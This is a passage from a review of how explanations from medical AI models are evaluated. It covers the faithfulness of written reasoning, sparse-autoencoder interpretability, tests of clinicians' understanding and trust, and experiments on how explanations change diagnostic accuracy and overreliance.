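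Afolabi and colleagues tried a simpler version, asking each model to quote the part of the question behind each reasoning step and then blanking out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This may understate the influence of the quoted facts, because another fact in the question can often support the same diagnosis. They also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. However, the correction rates are based on only 8 to 14 initially wrong answers per model, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points.

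Xu and colleagues changed details instead of removing them, for example by reversing a symptom or a patient's age group. In one case, after they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama 3.1 8B still referred to the acute form in its reasoning and gave the same answer. In 72.9% of cases across 11 models with readable reasoning, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change.

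That figure is less worrying than it looks, because a short explanation can reasonably leave out a change that does not affect the right answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The more worrying cases are the roughly 17% in which the model's answer changed but its reasoning did not mention the new detail. The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. Most of the 11 models were small, so these rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

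*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports that nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported a lesion in 41% to 62% of images from which the researchers had erased it. The models also reported a lesion in 9% to 31% of images that never had one. The researchers tested the models' answers, not their written reasons. But if a model reports a lesion whether or not one is present, a fluent description of the lesion is no evidence that the model detected it.

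### Reading the model's internal representations

Since the text can be misleading, some researchers examine the numbers inside the network, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability. One difficulty is that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the numbers from one layer, x, as a longer list of features, z, of which only a few are active at a time, and then reconstructs x from z. (These features are internal patterns, not inputs such as age.) *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimises:

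(squared difference between x and its reconstruction) + λ × (total strength of the active features)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Unlike the concept method TCAV, a sparse autoencoder can suggest patterns that nobody has named, but someone then has to work out what they mean.

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied the method to MAIRA-2, which drafts reports on chest X-rays. They converted the 4,096 numbers that its middle layer produces for each token into 16,384 features, about 256 of which were active at a time. GPT-4o labelled nearly all the features. For each one, it received 50 text examples and described how those that activated the feature strongly differed from those that did not activate it at all.

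The researchers checked each label by having a language model use it to predict which of up to 200 new examples would activate the feature. They scored these predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall. Only 288 features (1.8%) had labels that scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) had labels that scored below 0.5. One of the best labels, for descriptions of a chest tube's placement or removal, scored 0.96. Another, for the word "however" in reports, scored 0.93.

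The researchers treat 0.5 as the score for random guessing, but a label vague enough to match every example would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.67. This matters because their labels tended to be too general. The researchers also gave GPT-4o no images, because they doubted it could read X-rays. If a feature responded to a text marker on the film that the report never mentioned, its label would probably be wrong, yet a hospital would most want to find hidden cues of this kind.

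A good label describes when a feature is active, but not how it affects the report. To test the features' effects, Bouzid and colleagues artificially strengthened selected features and compared the new reports with the originals. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way without changing in other ways. Across all the features, about 35% of reports did not change. When the researchers strengthened a feature labelled as immediate notification of findings by telephone, one new report described a collapsed lung that was not in the original. The labels are therefore useful for choosing further tests, but they do not yet explain how MAIRA-2 writes a report.

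Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* that ten features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. This suggests that a small number of features can retain much of the useful information, but it does not show that their labels, again written by a language model, describe that information correctly.

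### Which older definitions and tests still apply

The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility applies fully to written reasons, but some of the tests for heat maps and feature weights do not.

| Older idea or test | Use with written reasons |
|---|---|
| Deletion | Works if researchers remove a patient detail and the question remains realistic |
| Stability | Works with repeated runs, because the text can vary even for the same patient |
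| Contributions that add up to the prediction | Does not apply, because sentences give no number for each feature |
| Randomising the model's weights | Does not apply, because the model would write gibberish |
| Overlap with a radiologist's outline | Becomes similarity to an explanation written by a person, and still measures plausibility |

Common measures of similarity to human text include BLEU and ROUGE, which compare wording, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. *Faithful Explanation Regeneration via Cauchy–Schwarz Mixture Information Bottleneck* notes that valid explanations can differ greatly in both wording and structure, so even a good one may score badly. These measures also don't show how an explanation affects a doctor. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* investigates this with radiologists.

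Counterfactual explanations can also be tested when a language model writes them. A model might write that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110, and researchers can run that case to check. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that the changes leading models propose nearly always alter the prediction but are usually much larger than necessary. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) advises scoring the ability to write counterfactuals separately from faithfulness, since a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

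Markus and colleagues define an explanation as complete if it gives enough information to compute the output. Explanations written by language models meet this definition too easily. Reasons for a diagnosis of pneumonia usually contain the word "pneumonia", so a reader can name the output without learning anything about the model. A better test is whether the reasons help to predict the model's output for a different patient. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' own explanations help with this kind of prediction, but it includes a failure from outside medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and cited occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person's race and marital status but not the occupation, the model reversed its prediction.

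## Testing whether people understand the model

A faithful explanation can still give its reader the wrong idea of the model. To check for this, researchers need a testable definition of understanding. One option is to define understanding as being able to do things that other people can't, such as predict the model's output for the next patient. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, but they do not regard any single ability as the whole of understanding.

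### Predicting outputs, changes and errors

Researchers can test at least three abilities:

- Forward simulation: people see a patient's data, usually with an explanation, and predict the model's output. Someone who understood the unedited pneumonia model would predict a lower risk for a patient with asthma than for a similar patient without it.
- Counterfactual simulation: people also see the output, and say how it would change if the data were different, for instance if the patient were ten years younger.
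- Error detection: people judge whether the model's output is wrong for this patient.

A forward simulation test must not show participants anything that reveals the model's output. SHAP explanations do reveal it, because the contributions and starting value add up to the prediction. Researchers can avoid this by explaining some predictions and then asking participants to predict the output for new patients without explanations. Doctors can also guess correctly without understanding the model. If they predict "high risk" whenever a patient looks very ill, they will often be right because a reasonable model gives the same answer. A fair test therefore needs patients for whom the model's output differs from ordinary medical judgement, as the pneumonia model's did for patients with asthma.

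Counterfactual simulation can show that someone understands an explanation but not the model. For example, the two sepsis models with identical SHAP values both predict a 60% risk for a patient with high lactate and confusion, with 30 points for lactate and 20 for confusion. Asked for the risk with confusion removed from the record, a reader might subtract 20 points and answer 40%. That is correct for the model in which the two effects add up, but the original model predicts 30% for lactate alone, so the reader would be wrong about that model despite reading the chart correctly.

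Error detection is the test closest to what a hospital needs, but it measures medical knowledge as well as understanding of the model. A radiologist can see that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing anything about the network that produced it. Someone who follows every term of a model could still miss an error because they lack the medical knowledge. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

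### How faithful an explanation has to be

Developers who choose an explanation method by its deletion score assume that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better. Baer and colleagues describe a study by Colin and colleagues in which people learned from saliency maps and then predicted a network's output for new images. The study found no clear link between the maps' faithfulness scores and the accuracy of people's predictions, and for some sets of images the link was negative. But the maps came from different methods, so they differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness.

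Baer and colleagues therefore varied only faithfulness. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them unlabelled curves of 200 points each. Every curve contained a peak or a valley 30 points long, hidden among random wiggles of about the same size. A simulated AI put curves with a peak in class A and those with a valley in class B. A heat map marked the part of the curve that had determined the class, but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley, so people still had to work out the rule.

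The researchers made some heat maps less correct by shifting them sideways. Each participant belonged to one of four groups, whose maps covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true region. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for another 20 without feedback. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Overlap of the heat map with the true region | Average accuracy of people's predictions | People who described the right rule |
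|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People with 70% correct maps did clearly worse than people with fully correct ones. Reducing the overlap further, to 55%, made no meaningful difference, and the researchers could rule out a further drop in accuracy of 10 percentage points or more. They interpret this as a threshold between 70% and 100%. However, accuracy with 70% correct maps was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with both a loss of almost 15 points and no loss.

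The averages don't show that even fully correct maps failed to help many participants. With these maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many others stayed near 50%. With maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got above 75%.

Of the 23 participants who predicted the model's output successfully, only 12 described its rule correctly, while 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Others may have found a method that worked on these curves without understanding why. A doctor using such a method could predict a pneumonia model's output from inhaler prescriptions without knowing that the model used the asthma diagnosis. The doctor would then predict wrongly for a patient with asthma but no inhaler.

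The percentages measure overlap with a known region, which is different from a deletion score, and they are not a standard for clinical heat maps. Because every group saw some kind of map, the experiment cannot show whether the poorer maps were useless or misleading. Doctors reading a heart tracing would also have knowledge that these participants lacked. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiment did not test whether people notice a faithful explanation of a faulty model.

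### What questionnaires measure

A questionnaire is easier to run than any of these tests. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists questions researchers have asked users, such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" In one study it covers, researchers instead tracked how people's behaviour towards the AI changed as it made errors.

Two questionnaires are designed specifically for explanations. With the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, users judge whether an explanation is, for example, understandable, complete and sufficiently detailed. Holzinger and two colleagues published the System Causability Scale in 2020 to measure causability, the causal understanding that an explanation gives an expert. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, including one that they did not need more references, such as medical guidelines, in the explanations. The total is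 divided by 50, so scores run from 0.2 to 1. The score reflects users' own opinions of an explanation, so a doctor could give a perfect score and still be unable to predict any of the model's outputs.

Baer and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their performance. Among participants shown fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those shown maps that were 55% correct, 37% agreed, although only 2 of the 48 could describe the rule. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy in the group with fully correct maps, and mostly hardly at all in the other groups. Even with fully correct maps, ratings were unrelated to accuracy among people who predicted poorly. These comparisons were exploratory and the groups were small, but they suggest that self-ratings are least informative when an explanation is flawed or its reader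 is confused, the cases a hospital most needs to detect.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated visual explanations with and without accompanying text from a language model. The text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Fluent text could produce such gains whether or not it helped anyone predict the model's behaviour. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) measured both perceived and actual understanding of a cancer-risk model's outputs among members of the public and medical students, which is a better design for telling the two apart.

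### Confidence without accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested explanations by having 37 participants judge whether cases were risky, in 3,735 reviews altogether. The screen showed the case data, the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values. The charts used eight variants of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in absent features. After each case, participants rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

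No variant reliably improved the reviewers' accuracy, but several made them more confident. With three of the variants, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about 1.5 to 1.6 times the odds without an explanation. The paper's abstract overstates this result by calling the increase in confidence consistent, since it was close to zero with one variant. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

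Faithfulness scores predicted clarity poorly. The variant that sets absent features to zero had the best deletion score, and one that fills them in from past cases whose predictions fall within a chosen range had the best insertion score. Reviewers found both more confusing than average. The variant they rated clearest draws each absent feature separately from the whole data set, ignoring correlations between features.

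Little of the study was clinical. Only five of the 37 participants were professional reviewers, and they were fraud analysts. One of the five data sets was medical and used six measurements to predict risk in pregnancy. On every data set, most reviewers reported no particular knowledge of the subject.

The lack of improvement in accuracy may therefore not carry over to medicine. A doctor who knows why lactate rises can get more from a SHAP chart than someone who knows lactate only as a label, and can examine the patient if the chart looks odd. The finding about clarity is more likely to transfer. About two-thirds of the participants already knew about Shapley values. If a good faithfulness score does not ensure that a chart is clear to them, developers cannot assume that it does so for a nurse who has never seen a SHAP chart. The participants' familiarity also makes it doubtful that training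 clinicians to read these charts would be enough to prevent unjustified confidence.

### Which explanations clinicians and patients prefer

Clinicians who compare explanations of tabular data tend to choose attributions. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German professionals who treat heart patients, 12 of them cardiologists. All saw explanations of the same patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP attributions first, ahead of counterfactuals and if-then rules.

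Brown and colleagues found the same order with 39 nurses and physicians, but smaller differences. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants' agreement that an explanation had increased their understanding of the model averaged 0.74 for attributions, 0.55 for counterfactuals and 0.52 for rules. Nearly half wanted to see several types together. As a behavioural measure, the researchers also asked clinicians to rank the five features that best indicated a patient's risk before and after each explanation. On average, an explanation changed the rank of fewer than one feature. This shows that explanations had some influence on clinicians' thinking, but not whether the new rankings were better.

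Preferences also depend on what clinicians are used to. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten Italian clinicians to assess predictions of whether patients with Covid-19 needed a hospital bed. Infectious-disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their reviews, and emergency doctors in 44%. The emergency doctors chose a small decision tree in 36%, and one said it resembled the flowcharts doctors follow in their heads. Two clinicians who thought aloud while they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree.

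The same clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones. Some of these patients may have been borderline, since "incorrect" meant only that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done. The study also had no group that saw no explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused the agreement. But it does show that clinicians can like an explanation and rate it as helpful without detecting the model's errors.

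Patients and doctors may want different kinds of explanation. According to the news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave the best ratings to a box around the finding in the image combined with a written report.

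Such studies are good at finding problems with presentation. The heart specialists wanted normal ranges on the SHAP chart, and some misread separate counterfactuals as successive steps. Developers can fix both problems. But people can also approve of an explanation because they misunderstand it. When Haas and colleagues asked what the SHAP explanation conveyed about the prediction's reliability or accuracy, nine of the 15 participants made positive comments, although a SHAP chart does not show how often the model is right. Ten participants also said that the chart agreed with their clinical reasoning, and some may have taken this agreement as a sign of accuracy.

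### What raises trust

Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, tested whether accuracy or explainability matters more to clinicians' trust. In this vignette study, 275 Spanish healthcare professionals each rated 16 scenarios that varied eight characteristics of a clinical AI system. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on trust, compared with only 0.10 for stated accuracy. A familiar interface (0.71) and agreement among colleagues (0.64) mattered about as much as explainability.

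The size of such effects depends on how much the versions in the scenarios differ. For example, raising accuracy from 90% to 92% would change trust less than raising it from 60% to 95%. Even so, if trust ratings respond strongly to explainability and weakly to accuracy, a developer could raise them by adding explanations to a poor model.

By contrast, Wighton (2026) reports in *Medical AI* that, in a survey experiment with 3,000 American adults, the AI's performance was the strongest influence on patients' trust and on which medical visit they chose. According to HPN Online's *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI When Clinicians Still Involved* (2026), respondents preferred systems that performed at least as well as specialists. That comparison may mean more to people than a percentage alone. The two experiments asked different groups about different characteristics, so their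 results do not contradict each other, but they show that the Spanish result does not apply to trust in medical AI in general.

Doctors' trust in an explanation seems to depend on its plausibility. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), whose medical part used chest X-rays, students without medical expertise tended to trust explanations that were faithful to the model, though the effect was not always statistically significant. Doctors tended to trust explanations that matched their own medical knowledge. A doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* likewise preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Doctors might therefore rate an explanation highly for trust when it is plausible but unfaithful.

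Many evaluations nevertheless count higher trust as a benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Whether this is good depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose explanations raise average trust from 3 to 4 out of 5 at two hospitals, one using a model that is right 95% of the time and the other using a model that is right 60% of the time. The same increase could help patients at the first hospital and harm them at the second.

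Trust ratings are more informative when researchers collect them separately for correct and incorrect predictions, as *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) did. Participants in that study were fairly confident in correct outputs with or without an explanation, but their confidence in incorrect ones tended to rise with more explanation. Wagner and Schlippe report that half of the physicians in their study trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation they tested.

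Researchers can also infer trust from people's decisions. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so with 257 medical students, who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with help from an AI that was right in 73% of cases. When the AI explained its recommendations, the students treated it as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was.

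## Effects of explanations on clinical decisions

Explanations could improve decisions even if they make clinicians overestimate a model, because following a model that is usually right helps in most cases. Researchers have to measure the decisions themselves to find out. Most have used vignette studies, in which clinicians judge cases presented as text or images and their answers don't affect any patient's treatment.

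### Isolating the effect of an explanation

Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own and 80% when they see a model's prediction with a heat map as an explanation. The prediction alone might have produced the whole gain, so researchers need a third condition in which doctors see the prediction without the explanation.

Some studies do not test AI predictions without explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants judged four cases using the Centor score, a standard checklist, and then four more using an AI's predictions and one of three kinds of supporting information. An improvement over the checklist could come from the predictions, the supporting information or practice.

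Researchers also need to analyze the effects of correct and incorrect advice separately, since an average can hide opposite effects. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, AI support raised dermatologists' accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, but accuracy rose by 3 points when the advice was correct and fell by 7 when it was incorrect.

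If the advice is right in a share p of cases, the average effect of adding an explanation is:

p × (change in accuracy when the advice is right) + (1 − p) × (change when it is wrong)

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the 257 medical students mentioned in the previous section divided 100 points among five possible drugs for each written case, before and after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. About half of them also saw the model's reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The average effect was therefore a gain of about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9).

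If those two changes stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any model that was right more than about 44% of the time. But a higher average can conceal losses in some groups. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 12.4 points among the more able students who were suitably unsure of their answers. A hospital would not want to mislead its most careful doctors, even if less able ones gained more.

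Overreliance means following advice when it is wrong. Its opposite, underreliance, means rejecting advice when it is right. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024) measures overreliance by counting the cases in which participants accepted a wrong prediction. This is simple, but some of them might have made the same mistake without the AI. If doctors record an answer before they see the advice, researchers can use stricter measures:

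- Overreliance rate: of the cases in which the doctor was right and the model wrong, the share in which the doctor switched to the wrong answer.
- Underreliance rate: of the cases in which the doctor was wrong and the model right, the share in which the doctor kept the wrong answer.

### Heat maps on scans and X-rays

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, recorded the answers needed for these measures. They asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to read up to 25 brain scans each and distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of glioma, from lower-grade tumours. The surgeons answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing a saliency map.

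Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the map as well. The last step was not statistically significant, and the AI alone scored 88.0%. The counts of individual decisions show where the gains came from:

| | Surgeon right alone | Right after the AI's answer | Right after the saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (670 decisions) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| AI wrong (89 decisions) | 50 | 42 | 43 |

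When the AI was wrong, surgeons gave up 8 of their 50 correct answers after seeing its answer, an overreliance rate of 16%. When the AI was right, they kept 58 of their 94 wrong answers, an underreliance rate of 62%. The map had little effect on either problem. After seeing it, surgeons changed 13 of 759 decisions, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse.

The maps may have failed because, like other heat maps, they did not describe the clinical features in the highlighted areas. Jin and colleagues had used the method that scored highest for faithfulness among the 16 they compared, so they could not have solved the problem by choosing a more faithful one from that set. The study design may also have understated the maps' effect, because surgeons always saw the map last and may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given twice.

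One earlier hope was that image explanations would expose a biased model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 the predictions alone. The explanations highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used most.

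When clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over their unaided accuracy, a gain that includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that it still fell by about nine points when explanations accompanied the biased predictions. The researchers concluded that the explanations had not mitigated the harm. A faithful explanation of a biased model should look wrong to an expert, but few of these clinicians seem to have used the explanations to detect the bias.

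### Explanations in words

A written explanation can name the features that a heat map only highlights. The largest test of such explanations with specialists is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (April 2026). It involved 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 23 to 30. One group had no AI. Each of the other three saw GPT-4's output in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

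Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the list of five were not significantly more accurate than those without AI.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also improved its diagnoses, from 75% correct to 80%, a difference of one case in 20. A radiologist who copied the diagnosis without reading the reasoning would still have gained those 5 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues also analyzed only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, the reasoning had no significant effect, though they note that this comparison leaves out cases where the AI's help made a larger difference. In a separate analysis that adjusted statistically for whether the AI's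 output was correct, the group shown the reasoning still did better than the group shown only the diagnosis. The experiment therefore supports giving radiologists the GPT-4 output that includes step-by-step reasoning, but it remains uncertain how much the explanation itself contributed.

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 30.4% of cases when they saw the reasoning, and in 25.0% to 30.6% when they saw the bare diagnosis, depending on whether its brief comments were correct. These figures do not support the researchers' suggestion that reasoning helped radiologists to recognise errors, at least compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the list of five followed wrong diagnoses much more often, in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. The researchers think a long list can seem to cover every possibility, which discourages doctors from considering others.

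Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared people with different levels of expertise in diagnosing skin disease. They first asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Each person saw 12 images, 10 of which the AI classified correctly. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from participants' unaided answers.

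| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. One would expect this if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge it. Written explanations produced the largest net gain, but only because the AI was right five times out of six.

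The same researchers gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. When the physicians saw no prediction, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference of 8.1 points was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with the explanation having any effect from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4.

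Accuracy is a poor measure of overreliance in the study by Xu and colleagues, because the experienced physicians started out right only about one time in nine and so had few correct answers to lose. If a physician replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, the physician has followed bad advice but accuracy stays the same. The finding that wrong predictions barely reduced these physicians' accuracy is therefore weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that experienced physicians resist the AI's errors.

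The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. They called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was right, and found more of them among the students. This fits the idea that expertise protects people from deferring to AI, but the measure has a similar weakness, because a student who ignored the AI and did not know the disease would also count as deferential.

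When physicians saw written explanations, the correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is useful because a physician whose confidence tracks accuracy is more likely to ask for a second opinion when one is needed.

The timing of the advice may matter too. Some participants saw the AI's output before answering, while others had to answer first. The order made no difference to final accuracy, but seeing the AI's output first increased the share of deferential physicians, with the largest increase (19 percentage points) among those given written explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The neurosurgeons' results suggest a possible drawback, because many of them, having answered first, kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

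### Deliberately faulty explanations

Researchers can test whether clinicians use the content of an explanation by changing that content while keeping the advice the same. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, did this with a model that recommends insulin doses. Its explanations list the factors behind a dose, such as earlier blood sugar readings, including combinations of two factors.

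Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first without AI, then with an AI-recommended dose, and then with the recommended dose and its explanation. On average, their doses differed from those of an expert panel by 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the recommendation and explanation. The improvement from no AI to recommendation with explanation was significant, but neither of the two steps between them was. The clinicians saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Junior clinicians improved significantly, whereas senior clinicians hardly changed.

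For ten cases, the researchers then shuffled the explanations, giving each factor a contribution that belonged to another. Experts confirmed that the shuffled explanations made no medical sense, but the clinicians were not told. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that the clinicians had been reading the explanations, not just reacting to their presence. However, the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation would score lower.

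The proper explanations raise a different concern, because the researchers had adjusted them to agree with medical guidelines. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3, and the blood sugar after lunch had then risen. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. Experts judged this to be wrong, so the researchers reversed the effect given in the explanation but left the dosing model unchanged. If the model did respond to the combination in the wrong direction, the new explanation was more plausible but hid a fault that a clinician needed to know about.

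The content of explanations seems to have mattered less to the radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases if the explanation's reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was incorrect. They may have paid little attention to the explanation and followed the diagnosis because the scan supported it.

### Showing how reliable the model is

A developer can show doctors how well a model has performed on similar patients instead of giving reasons for a prediction. A doctor who learns that the model was right for 60 of 100 such patients knows to be careful. The doctor cannot tell from this record whether the prediction for a new patient is correct, and so still needs other evidence to decide.

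Information about a model's training and testing affects clinicians' confidence. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), physicians chose between two cancer treatments using the results of a clinical trial and a model's estimates. Their confidence rose when they learned that the model's training data came from similar patients, and fell when they learned that the data came from dissimilar patients or that the model had failed a validation test. These reactions are sensible, but they do not show that the physicians chose better treatments.

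Information about a model's quality may also come too late, since many physicians followed the model's estimates before receiving any. In one scenario, the trial found a treatment beneficial but the model predicted no benefit, and 66% of participants switched to the other treatment. A hospital that wants clinicians to use this information should therefore show it before or alongside the prediction.

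Showing the model's uncertainty about each case is another option. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports a randomised trial in which 30 pharmacists checked medications. Bad advice from a black-box AI lowered their accuracy. When the AI also displayed its uncertainty, the pharmacists had some protection against advice to approve the wrong medication, and they generally decided faster.

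In the experiment with medical students, some saw a single recommended drug, while others saw two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding a written explanation reduced accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a persuasive explanation made students falsely certain despite the stated probabilities. The pharmacists saw no such written explanation, so displaying uncertainty may work better without one.

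### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared advice alone with explained advice reached quite different results:

| Experiment | Explanation | Effect of adding it to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, neurosurgeons | Saliency map | 0.8 points more accurate, not significant |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | 7.2 points more accurate, but the diagnoses were also better |
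| Xu and colleagues, primary care physicians | Written explanation | 8.1 points less accurate, not significant |
| Khanna and colleagues, medical students | Written explanation | 3.3 points more accurate on average |
| He and colleagues, hospital clinicians | List of factors | Dose 0.12 units closer to the experts', not significant |

Part of the variation is probably chance, since several of these experiments were too small to detect a modest effect. Explanations also have little room to improve accuracy when the task is easy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners explanations of lung diagnoses as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The format affected how long they took but not their accuracy, which was 97.5% with a reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one.

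The type of explanation also seems to matter. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that several studies linked examples and concepts to better decisions, while the evidence for attributions was less clear. For melanoma, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reported that explanations combining text with marked regions made dermatologists more confident than plain AI did. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), reported better diagnoses with such explanations.

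Less experienced people tend to gain more from good advice and to be less able to recognise bad advice. Junior clinicians benefited most from the insulin explanations and suffered most from the shuffled ones. But expertise did not always protect people, as the more able medical students lost accuracy when an explanation supported a wrong drug, perhaps because more of their initial answers were correct.

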